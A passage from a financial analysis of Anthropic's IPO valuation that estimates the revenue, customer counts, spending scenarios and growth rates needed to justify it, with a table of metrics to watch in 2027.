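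Lorica points out that customers will pay only for what AI adds, so the revenue available to AI developers is less than the full $40 trillion. If AI spending reaches 2.4% of the value of knowledge work, the gains must exceed 2.4% for customers to benefit. US finance chiefs expected AI to raise revenue per worker by 1.8% in 2026, and only part of that would be profit that could pay for AI. Customers' gains would therefore have to grow several times over by 2031, although the 1.8% is an average that includes many firms that barely use AI.

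### How many contracts

The target equals 387,000 contracts of $1 million a year. The last column of the table shows how many employees a customer needs to justify each contract if it spends $801 per employee per month on AI and 40% of that spending goes to Anthropic.

| Yearly value of each contract | Contracts needed for $387 billion | Needed if businesses supply 80% | Employees per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
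| $1 million | 387,000 | 310,000 | 260 |
| $10 million | 38,700 | 31,000 | 2,600 |
| $100 million | 3,870 | 3,100 | 26,000 |

The United States has about six million employers. If 0.9% of them have at least 250 employees, as Allen's figures suggest, that is about 54,000 firms, and the European Union has roughly as many. With contracts of $1 million each, Anthropic would need more than three times that combined total in customers. With contracts of $100 million, it would need 3,870 customers, almost twice the number of companies on Forbes magazine's list of the 2,000 largest listed companies in the world. BBVA, with more than 120,000 staff, would pay about $36 million a year for ChatGPT at a standard business rate.

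Assuming that all contracts are the same size makes the task look harder than it is, because customers' spending varies widely. Anthropic earned about $35 billion in the year to September, so it has to grow 11-fold to reach $387 billion. If its mix of customers stayed the same, it would need about 130,000 customers paying at least $100,000 a year, including 21,000 paying more than $1 million and 2,700 paying more than $10 million. There are enough large companies for that, but most of the biggest would have to pay more than $10 million a year.

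Anthropic could also grow by getting more from each customer. Customers spending more than $100,000 spent an average of $2.2 million over the year. If both their number and their average spending rose 3.3-fold, Anthropic would have 39,000 of them spending $7.3 million each, which would be enough. So far, most of the growth seems to have come from having more of these customers. Ehsan reports that their number rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, about the same twelvefold rise as in Anthropic's quarterly revenue. Many of them were probably already customers but had spent less than $100,000 before, which would fit Anthropic's very high revenue retention.

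These figures measure what customers spend, but few customers have committed to keep spending it. Anthropic's remaining performance obligations would have to reach $194 billion, 14 times the September figure, to equal half of a year's revenue at the target. Anthropic could meet the revenue target without those commitments, but its shareholders would have little protection against a bad year.

### Three ways to get there

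If businesses supply 80% of Anthropic's revenue and Anthropic gets 40% of what businesses spend on AI, businesses would have to spend about $775 billion a year on it, more than four times Menlo's estimate for September. That would leave room for OpenAI, which would need about 21% of the market if half of the $322 billion it needs under the same assumptions came from businesses. The scenarios below show different ways to reach the total, using invented mixes of customers.

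| Scenario | What businesses pay for | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Broad and shallow | 450 million office workers at $100 a month and 20 million developers at $1,000 | $780 billion |
| Narrow and deep | 5 million employees at $10,200 a month, 15 million at $801 and 100 million at $16.32 | $776 billion |
| Agents replacing purchased labour | $350 billion of tools for employees and $425 billion of work that customers used to buy from people | $775 billion |

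The broad scenario covers about 450 million people, roughly the number of commercial seats Microsoft has. Nearly all their employers would have to pay for AI, at about $100 a month per person, more than three times Copilot's original price of $30. In the hypothetical department that saves two hours per person a week, $100 a month breaks even if employees use 47% of the saved time productively. But that department's staff cost $90,000 a year each, and many of the 450 million earn far less, so saving their time is worth less. The price would also have to stay near $100 despite competition, and OpenAI has already sold chatbot accounts to a US bank for less than $7.

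In the narrow scenario, 79% of the money comes from five million people. This resembles the concentrated spending that Ramp sees today and requires no change in how most companies use AI. But Ramp has more than 70,000 business customers, so its top 1% is only about 700 firms, and five million employees would mean an average of more than 7,000 at each. Far more companies, or much larger ones, would have to spend at this rate. The world has perhaps 30 million professional developers, and many are paid less than $10,200 a month. A company would spend that much on a developer only if agents did the work of several people, or if it was buying tokens for a product whose customers were willing to cover the cost. The spending would also have to continue if venture funding fell.

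The formula based on employees doesn't work for agents that replace labour, because a customer may spend more on AI while it employs fewer people. A different one does:

revenue from agents = cost of the labour replaced × price of the agents relative to that cost × the supplier's share

If a retailer pays a call centre $5 per enquiry and switches to an agent that charges $1.50, it pays 30% as much. At that ratio, $425 billion a year spent on agents would replace about $1.4 trillion of labour. That is three quarters of the nearly $1.9 trillion Gartner forecast for IT services in 2026, or the pay for 28 million jobs at $50,000 each. If competition pushed the agents' price down to 10% of the labour cost, they would have to replace more than $4 trillion of labour to bring in the same revenue, over a tenth of the value the prospectus attributes to knowledge workers.

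Present job losses are far too small for this. Finance chiefs' answers implied that AI would cut 502,000 US jobs in 2026. At $90,000 a job and a price ratio of 30%, replacing them would bring the whole industry less than $14 billion. Agents can also do work that nobody was paid to do before, as in GitHub's rewrite, but customers will probably pay less for it because they have no existing expense to cut.

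Anthropic's 40% share is hardest to defend here, because software firms such as Salesforce already have the customers' records and contracts. If Anthropic sold the agents directly, 40% of $425 billion would be $170 billion. If software firms sold them instead and spent 30% of their revenue on tokens, 40% of that spending would bring Anthropic only $51 billion.

A mixture of the three scenarios is more plausible than any one alone. Half of the broad scenario and a quarter of each of the others would give about the same total. Anthropic would still need businesses to pay for AI for about 235 million ordinary office workers and developers, and agents to replace about $350 billion of labour. Coding made Anthropic's revenue grow enormously without either, but each scenario depends on a kind of customer that is still uncommon.

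### Growth of 3% a month

The valuation requires growth of 42% a year, which is equal to 9.2% a quarter or 3.0% a month. Nolan reported that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, about five times the required quarterly rate. (Mowshowitz's figure of 45% was based on preliminary revenue of $16.8 billion.) AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October, about half the required monthly rate.

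Much of the difference is timing. Quarterly growth compares one three-month total with another, so the third quarter's 47% includes growth from May and June. Anthropic's run rate grew 4.5% a month, from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion at the end of September. Ramp's customers spent almost the same amount on tokens in August and September, so both sources show a slowdown in late summer, although it was sharper at Ramp.

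They disagree much more about October. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's run rate rose about 14% that month, to $81 billion, while Kharazian found that Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's tokens rose 0.5%. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic grew from 43.7% to 44.8%, so token spending per paying customer fell by about 2%.

Ramp's data exclude sales through cloud marketplaces, which account for nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. If the rest of Anthropic's revenue grew at the rate in Ramp's data, marketplace sales would have had to grow about 28% in a month to explain the gap. Large companies might have increased their use that quickly after Opus 5.5 was released, but such fast growth would be remarkable.

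The calendar probably contributed to the 14% rise. The run rate relies on 28 days of usage fees. American customers had 19 working days in the 28 days to the end of September, which included Labor Day, and 20 in the 28 days to the end of October. That 5% difference could account for up to a third of the rise. Anthropic warns in its filing that holidays can move the figure, Ehsan reports. Ramp's October also had one more working day than its September, which makes its 1.65% look weaker.

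Mowshowitz says Anthropic's third quarter was difficult partly because customers disliked several Opus models, Fable's rules on keeping customers' data caused problems, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and October's results are consistent with that. But the same filing warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

Anthropic's own revenue is better evidence about its valuation than Ramp's figures because it covers all of Anthropic's customers. Ramp's figures, which come out every month, are more useful as a warning about start-ups and other companies that pay by card.

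Anthropic's next quarterly result could mislead investors in the same way as OpenAI's. Even if its run rate stayed at October's $81 billion, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion, 19% more than in the third quarter. The year-end run rate will be a better test, and should be at least $86 billion if revenue grows 3% a month.

Even 3% a month is probably too low a standard for 2027, because growth usually slows as a company gets bigger. In the typical path that You and Bye describe, revenue triples in a year, then doubles, then grows 50%, and eventually grows 20% to 30% a year. If Anthropic doubled its revenue over the next year and then grew 50%, 30%, 25% and 20%, its revenue would rise from $68 billion to $397 billion, just above the target. If it grew 3% a month, or 42%, in the first year and then 35%, 30%, 25% and 20%, it would reach only $253 billion. A buyer at the IPO price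 should therefore hope for growth of about 6% a month, or 19% a quarter, during 2027.

### What to watch in 2027

The thresholds in the table follow from the target and the scenarios. They are rough, so a single reading on the wrong side of one would be weak evidence.

| Measure | Latest reading | Would support the IPO valuation | Would count against it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth | 47% | 19% or more during 2027 | Below 9% | Quarterly reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
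| Net revenue retention | About 900% | Above 140% at the end of 2027 | Below 120% | SEC filings, if Anthropic keeps disclosing it |
| Customers above $1 million | More than 1,900 | 4,600 by September 2027 | Below 3,700 | Same |
| Customers above $10 million | About 250 | 600 by September 2027 | Below 480 | Same |
| Top five customers' share of revenue | 21% | Below 15%, without a fall in their spending | Above 21% | Same, though companies need only name the largest |
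| Spending outside engineering | 28% | 40% by October 2027 | Below 28% | Ramp AI Index |
| Median monthly spending per employee | $16.32 | $23.50 by October 2027 | Below $20 | Ramp AI Index |
| Operating margin, excluding donations | 8% | 13% by the third quarter of 2027 | Below 8% | SEC filings |

Rijo reports that Anthropic's retention figures and customer counts appeared in both early versions of its prospectus. Accounting rules don't require these figures, so Anthropic could change how it calculates them or stop publishing them. If it stopped publishing them while they were getting worse, that would itself be bad news for shareholders.

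If retention were 120% instead of about 140%, Anthropic would need new customers to add 22% to its revenue every year to reach the target. The first retention figures of 2027 will be much higher than either percentage because they will compare spending with early 2026, when Anthropic was far smaller. Even if revenue didn't grow at all after September, first-quarter revenue would be 3.6 times its level a year earlier. Retention of 200% next spring would therefore be a poor result, and the thresholds in the table are only useful from late 2027.

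Because the customer counts cover 12 months of spending, they would also keep rising for a while if revenue stopped growing. If quarterly revenue stayed at $17 billion and the mix of customers didn't change, the number of customers spending more than $1 million a year would reach about 3,700 by September 2027. With revenue growth of 42%, it would reach about 4,600.

The 15% threshold for the top five is the share they would have if they kept spending $3.6 billion a quarter while total revenue grew 42%. A fall in their share is good news only if it comes from other customers' growth rather than the loss of a top customer. Kharazian's finding that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue from Ramp's customers is harder to interpret as success or failure, because the 80% figure would fall in the broad scenario but could stay about the same in the narrow one. In that case, the number of heavy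 spenders would matter more than their share.

Spending outside engineering is the best early sign of whether AI companies are finding new kinds of customers. If total spending grew 42% in a year and engineering spending grew 20%, the share outside engineering would rise from 28% to 39%. A rise that came entirely from customer support would be less encouraging, because cheap models can do much of that work. A rise that came only from engineers spending less would also be misleading. Kharazian says figures by department will soon be available weekly.

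Median spending has the most encouraging trend. In the broad scenario, firms spend $100 a month per office worker by 2031, which requires growth of 44% a year from today's median of $16.32. The median rose by $0.93, or 6%, in October, and at that pace it would double in a year. But the amount is so small that a few more chatbot licences can raise a company's spending by 6%, and it will take much longer to find out whether ordinary firms will pay $50 or $100.

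A 25% profit margin after tax requires an operating margin of about 32%, with corporation tax at 21%. Tunguz plans to watch whether AI developers keep gross margins, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, above 40%. A developer with a 40% gross margin could spend only about 8% of revenue on training new models, sales and most staff if it were to reach a 32% operating margin. A 40% gross margin might keep a developer in business, but it is too low for this valuation.

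In the second quarter, computing took 48% of Anthropic's revenue and other costs took 44%. If computing still took 48% in 2031, other costs would have to fall to 20% of revenue. On revenue of $387 billion, that would still be $77 billion, almost four times what Anthropic spends on them now. A steady rise in the margin from 8% to 32% over five years would add about five percentage points a year, which gives the threshold of 13%. Computing makes a steady rise unlikely, however. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due by the end of 2030, so a weak margin in 2027 would be easier to excuse if revenue had doubled than if it had grown 42%.
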